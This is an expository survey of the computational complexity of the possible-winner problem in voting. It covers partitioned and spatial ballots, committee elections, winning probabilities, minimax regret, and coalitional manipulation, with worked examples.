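A **kernel** is a smaller version of an input that has the same answer, can be computed in polynomial time, and has a size that depends only on the parameter. Every fixed-parameter tractable problem has a kernel. If the input size n is larger than f(k), the f(k) × nᵈ algorithm takes at most nᵈ⁺¹ steps, so we can solve the problem in polynomial time and replace the input with a trivial one that has the same answer. Otherwise the input is already a kernel. But f(k) can be enormous, so a kernel is more useful if its size is polynomial in k.

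Dey, Misra and Narahari (2015), in *Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting*, showed that the possible-winner problem has no polynomial kernel in the number of candidates under Borda, maximin, Copeland, Bucklin or ranked pairs. The result depends on an assumption that is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP but that most complexity theorists accept.

The reduction starts from Set Cover, the problem of choosing at most k sets from a list so that every element is in at least one of them. Each set becomes one partial vote. As in the exact cover proof for Borda, a candidate w can move, and moving w to the top of a vote pushes that set's elements down one place. For c to win, w must be at the top of exactly k votes and push down every element at least once. With 20 elements, the election has 43 candidates, but the list can contain about a million different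 sets, each with its own vote. A polynomial kernel would have to compress all these votes to a size that depends only on the 43 candidates.

If the incomplete ballots are all blank, the problem can be compressed. Dey and colleagues found polynomial kernels for Borda, maximin, Copeland and ranked pairs, provided that the number of blank ballots is at most polynomial in the number of candidates. In this case, the complete votes matter only through the scores or margins they produce, and the blank ballots are all alike. Partial votes, however, can differ from one another in exponentially many ways, and each difference may affect whether c can win.

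## Does it help if ballots are incomplete in a regular way?

The hardness proofs use ballots that few real voters would submit. When real ballots are incomplete, the cause is usually the way the organiser collects preferences. For example, customers give star ratings, viewers rank only the films they have seen, and pollsters know only that a voter leans left. If all the ballots are incomplete in the same regular way, the possible-winner problem becomes easy for some scoring rules but stays hard for others.

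### Ranked groups

Suppose a customer gives a and b five stars and c, d and e three. The ratings place a and b above the other three but don't order the candidates within either group, so the ballot has 2 × 6 = 12 completions. Kenig (2018) studies ballots of this form, called **partitioned preferences**, in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*. Online shops collect similar data when they treat a purchase as a stronger sign of interest than a bookmark, and a bookmark as stronger than a search. A ballot that ranks only a voter's favourites and puts everyone else below them is also partitioned, with one large group at the bottom.

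Kenig found a polynomial-time algorithm for every scoring rule with only two different values, including k-approval, and for the rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0). With arbitrary partial votes, the problem is NP-complete for 2-approval and for (2, 1, ..., 1, 0).

The algorithm first moves c to the top of its group on every ballot by swapping it with whichever candidate was there. This is safe because the swap cannot lower c's score or raise the other candidate's, and no other candidate moves.

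On other partial votes, ranking c as high as possible can make c lose. An example by Kenig, with the letters changed, uses the scoring vector (3, 1, 1, 0). Two voters rank cbxy, two rank bcxy, and a fifth has said only that b is above c. Before the fifth vote, b and c have eight points each. The highest place c can take on that vote is second, which puts b first, and b wins by 11 points to 9. But if the fifth voter ranks xbcy, b and c get one point each and tie for the win.

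After the first step, the algorithm distributes the remaining points. Another of Kenig's examples has six ballots under 2-approval:

| Ballot | Certain of a point | One point left for |
|---|---|---|
| {b, c, d, e} above a | c | b, d or e |
| {b, c, d} above {a, e} | c | b or d |
| {b, e} above {a, c, d} | b and e | Nobody |
| {b, d} above {a, c, e} | b and d | Nobody |
| {c, d, e} above {a, b} | c | d or e |
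| c above {a, b, d, e} | c | a, b, d or e |

Candidate c has four points, b has two, and d and e have one each. Candidate c wins alone only if every rival finishes with at most three. Giving the four remaining points to e, b, d and a, in that order, leaves b with three, d and e with two each, and a with one. A flow network finds such a distribution just as it does for plurality, except that several points may remain on one ballot, each for a different rival.

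This fails for arbitrary partial votes because a ballot that ranks x above y can give y a point only if it also gives x one. On a partitioned ballot, x and y would be in different groups, and the line between second and third place can fall inside only one group. So either x is certain to get a point or y is certain to get none, and whether y gets a point never depends on a choice about x.

Under the scoring rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), the first-place candidate comes from the top group and the last-place candidate from the bottom group. If there are at least two groups, no candidate is in both. On a blank ballot, c takes first place, so only last place is left to assign.

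When a rule has more values, the points within a group are no longer interchangeable. Under Borda, for example, three candidates might share places worth 5, 4 and 3 points, and a flow network cannot represent the choice of which candidate gets which score. Kenig reports that the problem is NP-complete for all rules with at least four different values, including Borda, and for most rules with three, such as (3, 1, ..., 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, ..., 0).

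For rules with unequal drops, this follows from Dey and Misra's proof, which needs only one undetermined pair per ballot. Such a ballot is partitioned, since the pair forms a group of two and every other candidate forms a group of one. Kenig left open the rules that give two points to a fixed number of top places, zero to a fixed number of bottom places, and one to every place in between, such as (2, 2, 1, ..., 1, 0).

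### Ranking only the candidates one knows

A viewer has seen three of five films and ranks them a, d, c. She has said nothing about b and e, so each could go anywhere in her ranking, and the ballot has 20 completions. Chakraborty and Kolaitis call this a **partial chain**, which is a full ranking of some of the candidates with no information about the rest. A partitioned ballot cannot express it, because she could rank an unseen film above or below all the films she has seen.

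Restricting ballots to partial chains does not make the problem easier under any of the hard pure scoring rules. Each ballot in the reductions leaves out at most two candidates, so the problem stays hard under these rules even if every viewer has seen all but at most two of the films.

We can see the difference between the two forms on a ballot with four candidates under 2-approval:

| What the voter has said | Who can get the two points |
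|---|---|
| Nothing | Any two of x, y, z and d |
| x and y above z and d | x and y |
| x above y | x and y, x and z, x and d, or z and d |

The first two ballots are partitioned and the third is a partial chain. On the third, x can lose its point only if z and d both get one. Chakraborty and Kolaitis use this dependence to encode 3-Dimensional Matching. The third ballot causes the difficulty even though its voter, who ranks x above y, has revealed more than a voter who ranks no one. The difficulty comes from whether one candidate's points depend on another's, not from how much information is missing.

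Some voters rank their favourite and least favourite candidates but leave the middle unranked. These ballots are partitioned, so the possible-winner problem under 2-approval can be solved in polynomial time for them. But Chakraborty and Kolaitis proved that the problem is NP-complete for many scoring rules with more than two distinct score values.

### Voters on a line

A pollster may know roughly where a voter stands without knowing her ranking. In spatial models of voting, candidates and voters are points, each dimension is an issue, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) assume that the candidates' positions are known, but each voter's position on each issue is only known to lie within an interval. A completion picks one position for every voter within these intervals.

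Suppose candidates a, b and c are at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and a voter is somewhere between 1 and 3. Her ranking changes at the midpoints between candidates, which are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so the possible rankings from left to right are abc, bac, bca and cba. No partial vote has exactly these completions. Every pair appears in both orders, so the partial vote would have to be blank, but a blank vote also allows acb and cab, which put the middle candidate last. Results about partial votes therefore do not automatically carry over to the spatial model.

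With 20 candidates on a line, there are at most 190 midpoints, so a voter has at most 191 possible rankings, compared with more than 10¹⁸ for a blank ballot. Imber and colleagues use this small number to find necessary winners in polynomial time under every scoring rule. They compare c with one rival at a time, as Xia and Conitzer do, but can try every possible ranking for each voter. This works for any fixed number of issues, although the number of rankings grows quickly as issues are added.

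Possible winners need another method, because the choices of different voters still multiply. Ten voters with 191 rankings each have more than 10²² completions.

Under k-approval on a line, each voter approves k neighbouring candidates. Imber and colleagues translate this into a scheduling problem:

- Each candidate is a time slot, in order from left to right.
- Each voter is a job that runs for k slots in a row. Her interval determines how early the job can start and how late it can finish.
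- The number of machines is the number of voters who can approve c. All of them do, since this gives c one more point and every rival at most one more.

Each approval occupies one machine for one slot, so c can win or tie exactly when all the jobs fit on the machines. All the jobs have the same length, so an existing algorithm can schedule them in polynomial time. The possible-winner problem on a line is therefore in P for every scoring rule with two values.

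Imber and colleagues also solved the problem for some rules with more score values, including those that give the top score to more than half of the places. Under these rules, every voter gives the top score to the candidates in the middle of the line, so anyone else can win only if every voter can give her the top score too. This is easy to check.

### Jobs with shapes

*Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) extended the method to every rule that awards points to a fixed number of places. Such rules are used in the Eurovision Song Contest, which awards points to ten places (12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1), and in the vote for the NBA's most valuable player, which awards points to five (10, 7, 5, 3 and 1).

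Take the vector (2, 1, 0, 0) and candidates a, b, c and d at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. A voter's position determines which two neighbours get points and which of them gets two:

| Voter's position | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Points for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
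| Above 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each voter is again a job that runs for two slots, but it now needs two machines in one slot and one in the other. Shachnai and colleagues call this sequence of machine counts a shape, here (2, 1) or (1, 2). The total number of machines equals c's intended winning score, and all of them must be busy in c's slot. Since c's final score is not known, the algorithm tries every possible value.

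Suppose there are four voters. Voter 1 is between 1.2 and 1.8, voter 2 is at 1.7, voter 3 is between 2.2 and 2.8, and voter 4 is between 2.8 and 3.2. Candidate c can get points only from voters 3 and 4, and at most two from each, so we try four machines:

| Job | Slot a | Slot b | Slot c | Slot d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, at 1.3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Voter 2, at 1.7 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Voter 3, at 2.7 | | 1 | 2 | |
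| Voter 4, at 3.1 | | | 2 | 1 |
| Machines in use | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The jobs fit, so c can tie with b for first place. No other shapes would work. If voter 1 moved past 1.5 or voter 4 stayed below 3, slot b would need a fifth machine.

To find such a schedule, the algorithm takes the job with the latest deadline and tries every start time S for it. If a schedule exists, there is one in which every job that could start before S starts by S, and all the others start at S or later. This holds because two jobs that break this rule can trade places, since they have the same length and can use the same shapes.

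The remaining jobs therefore split into a left group and a right group, which compete for machines only during the few slots around S. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the machines in those slots, then treats each group the same way. It stores the answers to smaller problems so it never solves one twice.

For k scoring places, n voters and m candidates, Shachnai and colleagues bound the running time by a constant times n^(1 + k + 3k²) × m³. The exponent of n is 15 with two scoring places and 311 with Eurovision's ten. The result shows that the problem is in P, but with exponents this large it does not provide a usable method.

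The method does not cover Borda, where every place except the last earns points. Shachnai and colleagues left this case open and noted that a hardness proof would also settle a question about manipulating Borda elections that had been open for more than a decade.

The regular forms make different rules easy:

| Rule | Arbitrary partial votes | Partitioned ballots | Partial chains | Intervals on a line |
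|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | P | P | P | P |
| k-approval, fixed k ≥ 2 | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | P |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | Open |
| (2, 1, 0, ..., 0) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | Open |

### More issues and unequal voters

The scheduling method relies on jobs of equal length, but with a second issue the lengths can differ. Imber and colleagues place most of the candidates in a row and put c far from the row on the second issue. Some voters are level with the row and approve k candidates in it. Others are level with c and approve c and the nearest k − 1 candidates in the row. The complete votes leave room for only one more approval per candidate in the row, so jobs of two lengths must share one machine. Scheduling them is NP-complete for k ≥ 3, and so is the possible-winner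 problem for k-approval with two or more issues.

The possible-winner problem remains easy under plurality and veto for any number of issues. A linear program identifies the candidates who could be ranked first or last on each ballot, and the flow networks used for partial votes then determine whether a given candidate can win.

Imber and colleagues study a version in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like. Each voter approves everyone within a certain distance, which can differ from voter to voter. Jobs in the corresponding scheduling problem can then have different lengths even on a line, that is, with a single issue, and the possible-winner problem is NP-complete in this case.

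Shachnai and colleagues showed that these hard cases are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, using an integer program similar to the one for partial votes. For scoring rules, their bound on the number of variables rises from 385 with three candidates to about 400 million with four.

Weights also make the problem harder when voters and candidates lie on a line. Under plurality, a voter known only to be somewhere between a and b, and far from c, must vote for a or b, so the same reduction from number partition works as for partial votes.

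Shachnai and colleagues found that for scoring rules with two values, the weighted problem on a line is in P if voters always approve at least half of the candidates, and NP-complete otherwise. If voters approve more than half, the argument about the candidates in the middle of the line applies again. Veto is therefore in P on a line, although with weighted blank ballots it is NP-complete for three candidates. Weighted Borda is NP-complete on a line with only four candidates.

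### Electing a committee

The possible-winner problem also arises when voters elect several candidates at once. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, study approval ballots on which a voter has approved some candidates, rejected others and left the rest undecided. Suppose a voter approves a, rejects e and has not decided on b, c and d. There are three versions:

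- **No further information:** she may approve any of the three, so the ballot has eight completions.
- **A ranking:** she ranks them b, c, d and will approve everyone down to some point. This gives four completions.
- **A partial order:** she has said only that b is above c, so she can approve c only if she approves b. This gives six completions.

The question is whether a given committee can win. Imber and colleagues fix the committee size because, for most of the rules they study, finding a winning committee is hard even with complete ballots if the size isn't fixed. They compare rules that differ in how many points a voter gives a committee. Under approval voting, she gives one point for each member she approves. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, she gives one point in total if she approves at least one member. Under proportional approval voting, she gives 1 point for the first member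 she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on.

| Undecided candidates | Approval voting | Chamberlin–Courant | Proportional approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | P | NP-complete | Left open |
| Ranking | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Partial order | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The NP-complete cases are already hard for committees of two.

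With no further information, the problem is easy under approval voting because every voter can approve all the undecided members of the committee and nobody else. Under Chamberlin–Courant, a voter gives the committee its point by approving just one member, but this also gives a point to every rival committee that includes that member. The voters must therefore divide their approvals carefully among the members.

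With a ranking, the situation is reversed. Under Chamberlin–Courant, each voter can approve candidates down to the first committee member and stop there. Under approval voting, a voter who ranks x, y and z above a committee member must also approve x, y and z to approve that member. The reduction from exact cover uses this dependency, with x, y and z as the elements of a triple.

The rival-by-rival test for necessary winners also works for committees. With 20 candidates and three seats, there are 1,139 rival committees to check. Imber and colleagues show that the test takes polynomial time for all three rules and all three kinds of ballot.

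Asking about a single candidate can be easier than asking about a whole committee. Under approval voting, if voters rank the candidates they are undecided about, we can decide in polynomial time whether a given candidate can be on some winning committee. This is because each voter who is undecided about the candidate can approve everyone in their ranking down to that candidate and stop there. A hiring panel could use this test to tell applicants early that they can no longer be chosen.

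*Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing a committee by asking voters further questions instead of working with the existing ballots. The model assumes that each voter accepts a range of positions on every issue and approves the candidates who fall within all her ranges. The chosen committee gives large groups of like-minded voters a proportional share of the seats. If there are enough voters, the average number of questions per voter depends on the number of issues and seats but not on the number of candidates.

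## What can be computed when the problem is hard or almost everyone can win?

The possible-winner problem is NP-complete under Borda, but this is a worst-case result. General-purpose optimisation software may well solve an organiser's particular election in seconds.

### Handing the problem to a solver

*Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* translates the problem into an integer program whose variables can only be 0 or 1. There is one variable x(v, i, p) for every voter v, candidate i and position p. It equals 1 if v puts i in position p. The program has four kinds of conditions:

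- On each ballot, every candidate has exactly one position.
- On each ballot, every position goes to exactly one candidate.
- If a partial vote ranks one candidate above another, the first has the smaller position number.
- No rival's total exceeds c's. If position p earns s(p) points, candidate i's total is the sum of s(p) · x(v, i, p) over all voters and positions.

The solutions are exactly the completions in which c wins or ties. A blank ballot over ten candidates takes 100 variables, compared with millions in the fixed-parameter algorithm's program. But unlike in that program, the number of variables grows with the number of voters. An election with 25 candidates and 10,000 voters needs 6.25 million variables, and programs of this kind often proved too large to load or too slow to solve.

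The method therefore tries to settle as many candidates as it can before it calls the solver:

1. It computes each candidate's highest possible score. Whoever has the highest of these is a possible winner, because no rival can exceed that score. A candidate whose highest possible score is below the average total cannot win, and neither can one who trails some rival in every completion.
2. For each candidate still in doubt, it tries to build a winning completion. It gives the candidate her best score on every ballot and places the others so that the current leaders gain as little as possible. If she wins, she is a possible winner. If she loses, some other completion might still elect her.
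3. Only the candidates who remain go to the solver.

The experiments used two real data sets. In one, 5,456 people rated up to 24 categories of travel attraction, and in the other, 228 people compared eight desserts two at a time. The synthetic elections had partial chains, partitioned ballots or irregular partial orders, and their voters were divided into three groups, with similar tastes within each group. The table covers synthetic elections with 25 candidates and between 10 and 10,000 voters.

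| | 2-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 75 | 75 |
| Elections that needed the solver | 13 | 9 |
| Unfinished after 2,000 seconds | 0 | 6 |
| Longest finished run with the solver | Under 148 seconds | 381 seconds |

Under Borda, elections that did not require the solver took less than 53 seconds. The solver was never used on the travel and dessert data, which took less than 23 seconds. In a further test, the first two steps settled every candidate in 91.62% of 10,000 synthetic Borda elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 voters. On partitioned ballots under 2-approval, the method was faster than Kenig's flow algorithm, even though Kenig's is guaranteed to take polynomial time.

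These results are consistent with the hardness proofs. The experiments cover two real data sets and the output of a few random generators, and the results depend on the generator. All six unfinished Borda elections had irregular partial orders, although the problem is also NP-complete for partial chains and partitioned ballots. A timeout doesn't prove that an election is intrinsically hard, since another solver or a better formulation might succeed, but it does show that elections can be slow to solve even when nobody designed them to be difficult.

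Elections whose ballots contained few comparisons never needed the solver, probably because almost any candidate can win such an election, which makes a winning completion easy to find. The answer is then quick to compute but of little use.

### Counting completions

According to *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, almost every film is typically a possible winner when people rank only the films they have seen. In *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination*, Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010) replace the yes-or-no question of whether a candidate c can win with c's **winning probability**, the fraction of completions in which c wins.

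We can count the completions in which c ties for first place in the five-vote plurality election used earlier. Vote 1 is blank, vote 2 ranks c above a, vote 3 ranks a above b and c, and votes 4 and 5 rank a and b above c. These ballots have 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 completions. Candidate c can share first place only if votes 1 and 2 both put c first, and each has two completions that do so. Vote 3 goes to a in both of its completions, so votes 4 and 5 must not both go to a as well, which leaves three of their four combinations. Candidate c therefore ties for first place in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 completions.

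| Candidate | Wins alone | Ties for first place | Winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 48 | 75% |
| b | 28 | 40 | 47% |
| c | 0 | 24 | 17% |

All three are possible co-winners, but their chances are very different. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a tie counts as a win for everyone in it.

The share of completions is a true probability only if each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking her ballot allows. Bachrach and colleagues call this assumption the best guess without other knowledge, but it is not neutral. Vote 2 does not rank b against c, yet c is above b in two of its three completions.

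### Why exact counting is hard

The class **#P** ("sharp P") contains the counting versions of problems in NP, which ask how many certificates there are instead of whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, because we could check whether the count is zero.

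Counting the completions of a single partial vote is already #P-hard. But Bachrach and colleagues show that the winning probability is hard to compute even under plurality when each ballot leaves only one pair of candidates unordered and so has just two completions. Their proof is a reduction from counting the ways to pair off the members of two groups.

Suppose worker 1 can do job x or y, worker 2 can do y or z, and worker 3 can do z or x. There are two ways to give each worker a different job. The election has a candidate c, plus one candidate for each worker and each job. Two ballots rank c first. For each of the six pairs of a worker and a job that worker can do, there is one ballot with the pair's two candidates in the top two places, in either order.

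Candidate c wins alone only if no rival gets more than one first place. Six rivals must share six first places, so each gets exactly one. Each worker is on two ballots, so each comes second on one, behind a job. Each job comes first only once, so the three ballots on which workers come second match the workers to three different jobs. Candidate c wins alone in 2 of the 2⁶ = 64 completions, one for each way to assign the jobs. If some workers can do more jobs than others, extra complete votes adjust the limits on first places.

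Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting such assignments is #P-complete, although finding one is easy. Under plurality, the flow algorithm likewise finds one winning completion in polynomial time, but counting them all is #P-hard, as it is under veto.

Counting the completions in which a candidate wins is easier when the incomplete ballots are all blank. Bachrach and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for plurality, veto and k-approval with fixed k, and for every scoring rule if only one ballot is blank. For example, suppose that in a four-candidate Borda election with one blank ballot, a has 11 points, c has 10, b has 8 and d has 7. Of the 24 ways to fill in that ballot, a wins alone in 12, c wins alone in 6, and the other 6 produce a tie for first place.

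- If the last voter puts c first, c has 13 points, and a must not come second. That leaves two choices for second place, two for third and one for fourth, or four rankings.
- If c comes second, c has 12 points and a must come last. Either b or d can be first, which gives two rankings.
- If c comes third or fourth, it cannot overtake a.

Candidate c wins alone in 6 of the 24 rankings. We can count these by filling the places from the top and multiplying the number of choices for each place. This works because a rival who is harmless in one place is also harmless in every lower place, so the number of choices for the next place doesn't depend on which candidates we have already placed.

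### Estimating the probability

Sampling avoids the count. An algorithm can draw r random completions, find the winner of each, and report the share that c won. Bachrach and colleagues show that

r = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

draws, rounded up, are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, that is 18,445 draws, regardless of the number of voters or candidates. The method works for every rule whose winner is easy to compute.

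Every completion must have the same chance of being drawn, which tossing a coin for each undetermined pair does not ensure. Vote 2 ranks c above a, and a coin toss between b and c would produce the ranking bca half of the time instead of a third. Bachrach and colleagues use a method by Mark Huber that draws the completions of a partial order with equal probability.

If c wins even one of the sampled elections, it is a possible winner, but it may still be one if it wins none. Suppose the example with workers and jobs has 20 of each, arranged in the same circular way. Candidate c then wins alone in 2 of 2⁴⁰ completions, or about one in 550 billion. Sampling will almost certainly estimate c's share of wins as zero, which is well within one percentage point of the truth but wrongly suggests that c cannot win.

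A relative guarantee, such as an estimate within 10% of the true value, would prevent this mistake. Ten percent of zero is zero, so the estimate would be zero when c cannot win and positive when it can, which would solve the possible-winner problem. Kenig and Kimelfeld (2019), in *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections*, conclude that under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can offer such a guarantee for scoring rules in general. They point out that relative accuracy matters for conditional probabilities, such as c's chance of winning if a certain voter ranks a first. These are ratios, and a small absolute error in a tiny denominator can distort them badly.

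Kenig and Kimelfeld did find an efficient algorithm that approximates the probability that c loses, with a relative guarantee. The same obstacle does not arise because deciding whether c can lose amounts to solving the necessary-winner problem, which is in P for every scoring rule. But a good estimate of the probability that c loses can still give a poor estimate of the probability that c wins. If c loses with a probability of 99%, an estimate within 1% of that value can imply a winning probability anywhere from roughly 0% to 2%.

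### When some votes are likelier than others

Past elections or surveys often show that some rankings are more likely than others. In the model of Hazon, Aumann and colleagues (2012), in *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty*, each voter has a list of possible full rankings with a probability for each, and the voters choose independently. Here is one of their examples, with the candidates renamed:

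| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| abdc: 1/3 | cbad: 3/4 | cbda: 9/10 |
| badc: 1/2 | badc: 1/4 | dacb: 1/10 |
| dabc: 1/6 | | |

If a random draw breaks ties, every candidate has some chance of winning under both plurality and Borda. Under plurality, c has a 73% chance and b has 18%, because voters 2 and 3 will probably both put c first, which is enough to win. Under Borda, b has a 70% chance and c has 23%, because voter 1 always puts c last and b is likely to be first or second on all three ballots.

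For a fixed number of candidates, Hazon and colleagues compute such probabilities in polynomial time with a list of tallies like the one for possible winners, except that each tally also carries its probability. In their plurality tests, where each voter had two possible first choices, a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory could handle 1,100 voters with four candidates in about 31 hours, but only 100 voters with seven candidates, in about an hour. If the number of candidates is unlimited, computing the probabilities is #P-hard for plurality, k-approval, Borda, Copeland and Bucklin, but sampling can again be used to estimate them.

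In *Most Expected Winner*, Ping and Stoyanovich (2021) propose the candidate with the best expected performance as a reasonable alternative to the most likely winner. Under a scoring rule, a candidate's expected total is the sum of her expected points on each ballot, so each ballot can be handled separately. The paper proves that the problem is still hard for incomplete preferences in general and identifies several types of ballot for which it is tractable.

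### Choosing the smallest worst-case shortfall

An organiser may have to name a winner without knowing how likely the rankings are. *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) uses **minimax regret** for this case. The regret of choosing a candidate is the winner's score minus the chosen candidate's score. A candidate's maximum regret is the largest regret in any completion, and the method picks the candidate whose maximum regret is smallest.

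In the five-vote plurality election, the worst case for choosing a is that votes 1, 2, 4 and 5 all go to b, who then beats a by four first places to one. The maximum regret of a is therefore 3. Candidates b and c could each end up with no first places while a has four, so each has a maximum regret of 4, and the method picks a.

Computing minimax regret requires each rival's largest possible lead over the chosen candidate, which Xia and Conitzer's algorithm for necessary winners computes. Lu and Boutilier (2020) show in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* that, for n voters and m candidates, the number of steps grows like nm³ under every scoring rule. Maximin and Bucklin also have polynomial algorithms. A candidate's maximum regret is zero exactly when she is a necessary co-winner, so computing minimax regret is coNP-hard under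 Copeland and ranked pairs.

The method can recommend somebody who cannot win. Lu and Boutilier show this with an election under 2-approval, which we can fill in with 41 voters:

- Ten voters approve a and b.
- Ten voters approve c and b.
- The other 21 rank b last, a above d, and c above e, and leave the rest open.

Candidate b gets 20 points in every completion. Each of the 21 voters must approve a or c, since d can only be in the top two if a is, and e only if c is. One of a and c therefore gets at least 11 of these votes. With its ten certain votes, that candidate has at least 21 points, so b always loses.

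| Candidate | Lowest score | Highest score | Maximum regret | Possible winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 31 | 21 | Yes |
| b | 20 | 20 | 11 | No |
| c | 10 | 31 | 21 | Yes |
| d | 0 | 21 | 31 | No |
| e | 0 | 21 | 31 | No |

If all 21 voters approve c and e, a falls 21 points short of c. Candidate b can never be more than 11 points behind, so minimax regret selects b.

Lu and Boutilier don't regard this as a flaw. They see b as a compromise with a guaranteed level of support, and suggest that anyone who insists on a possible winner can pick the one with the lowest maximum regret. But choosing b means knowingly electing someone who would lose under the voting rule however the votes are completed. The choice also considers only the worst case for each candidate. If all completions are equally likely, a and c each average 27.5 points, while b averages 20.

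The argument for b also assumes that points measure how good a candidate is for the group, so that losing by 11 is better than losing by 21. If all that matters is whether the right candidate wins, we can give the winner a score of 1 and everyone else 0. Every candidate who isn't a necessary winner then has a maximum regret of 1, and the method no longer distinguishes between them.

Minimax regret can also guide further questions. Lu and Boutilier's procedure finds the current recommendation and the rival who could beat it by the most, then asks a voter for the comparison that could shrink this lead the furthest. They tested it under Borda on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots from the 2002 election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates. To reach a regret of zero, it needed these numbers of comparisons per voter:

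| | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based questions | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Random questions | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Sorting every ballot completely | 25 | 33 |

An organiser willing to accept some risk can stop much sooner. In the Dublin data, fewer than six comparisons per voter reduced the regret to 18% of its initial value.

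## Can a candidate still win while votes are being counted?

On election night, officials know some ballots completely and others not at all. The unknown ones are **absent votes**, and in the possible-winner problem each of them is a blank ballot. Suppose 100 people have voted under plurality, and the first 80 ballots give a 35 votes, b 28 and c 17. If r votes are absent, two tests from *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* tell us where a candidate stands:

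- She is a possible winner exactly when her votes plus r are at least as many as any rival's votes.
- She is a necessary winner exactly when her votes are at least as many as any rival's votes plus r.

Here r is 20. Candidate c can reach 37 votes, more than a has now, so c can still win. Candidate b can reach 48, so a is not yet guaranteed to win. Both tests treat a tie as a win. To tie with a, c needs at least 18 of the last 20 votes. That may be very unlikely, but only the winning probability measures how likely c is to win.

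### When to stop counting or asking

Suppose the next ten ballots give six votes to a, three to b and one to c. The totals are now 41, 31 and 18, with ten votes to come. Candidate c can reach only 28 and cannot win. Candidate b can reach at most 41, so a is certain of at least a tie. If ties go to a, the count can stop here. If they go to b, counting must continue, but one more vote for a or c will guarantee that a wins.

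A rule with a fixed tie-breaking order always elects exactly one candidate, so officials can stop counting exactly when a candidate is a necessary winner. An organiser who is still questioning voters can use the same criterion. Lang describes a procedure that asks all voters for their favourite, then for their second choice, and so on until there is a necessary winner. In practice, this procedure needs far fewer answers than asking for full rankings.

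These tests assume a known number of voters. In an online poll that anyone may join, no lead is safe, so Lang suggests looking instead for candidates who are likely enough to win.

### Absent voters as a coalition

Suppose the last 20 voters know the other 80 ballots and want to elect c. Deciding whether they can is called **coalitional manipulation**, and it is the same mathematical problem as before. Candidate c is a possible winner exactly when these voters could make c win by working together, and a necessary winner exactly when they could not make c lose.

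Coalitional manipulation is the special case of the possible-winner problem in which every ballot is either complete or blank. A fast algorithm for possible winners therefore also solves manipulation, and a hardness proof for manipulation also applies to possible winners. The reverse does not hold, because under 2-approval, finding possible winners is NP-complete for arbitrary partial votes but easy when every ballot is complete or blank. In the easy case, we give candidate c an approval on every blank ballot, then check whether the second approvals can be distributed among the rivals without any of them overtaking c.

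Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, survey rules under which winners are easy to compute but a handful of absent votes makes the problem NP-complete:

| Rule | NP-complete from |
|---|---|
| STV | 1 absent vote |
| Second-order Copeland | 1 absent vote |
| Borda | 2 absent votes |
| Maximin | 2 absent votes |
| Copeland, unless a tie is worth half a point | 2 absent votes |

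Second-order Copeland breaks ties between Copeland winners by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each has beaten. The United States Chess Federation has used it as a tie-breaker. For ordinary Copeland with half a point for a head-to-head tie, the question was still open when Menton and Singh wrote.

Under the Borda rule, a second absent ballot makes the problem NP-hard. With one absent ballot, we put c first and fill the places below from the top down, each time with a rival who can receive the points without stopping c from winning. With two, each rival has a limit on the total points it can receive from both ballots. Suppose three rivals have limits of 4, 1 and 1 points. The places below c are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, so the first rival must come second on both ballots, and the other two must each come third on one ballot and last on the other. In the hardness proof, as in this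 example, the limits add up to exactly the number of points that the rivals have to share, so every rival must reach its limit exactly. Finding two rankings that produce a given list of sums is known to be NP-hard.

### Why one absent vote is enough under STV

Menton and Singh retrace Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 proof for STV. The proof reduces from exact cover, so we can reuse the example with elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4}, of which only the first two form an exact cover.

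In this election, c starts with 36 first places and its main rival w with 35. The six elements' candidates and an extra candidate d start with 34 each. If d or an element's candidate drops out, all its votes go to w, and c can no longer catch up. Candidate c gains votes only when w drops out. So c needs w to be in last place once the early rounds are over, which means that d and all six elements' candidates must have gained votes by then.

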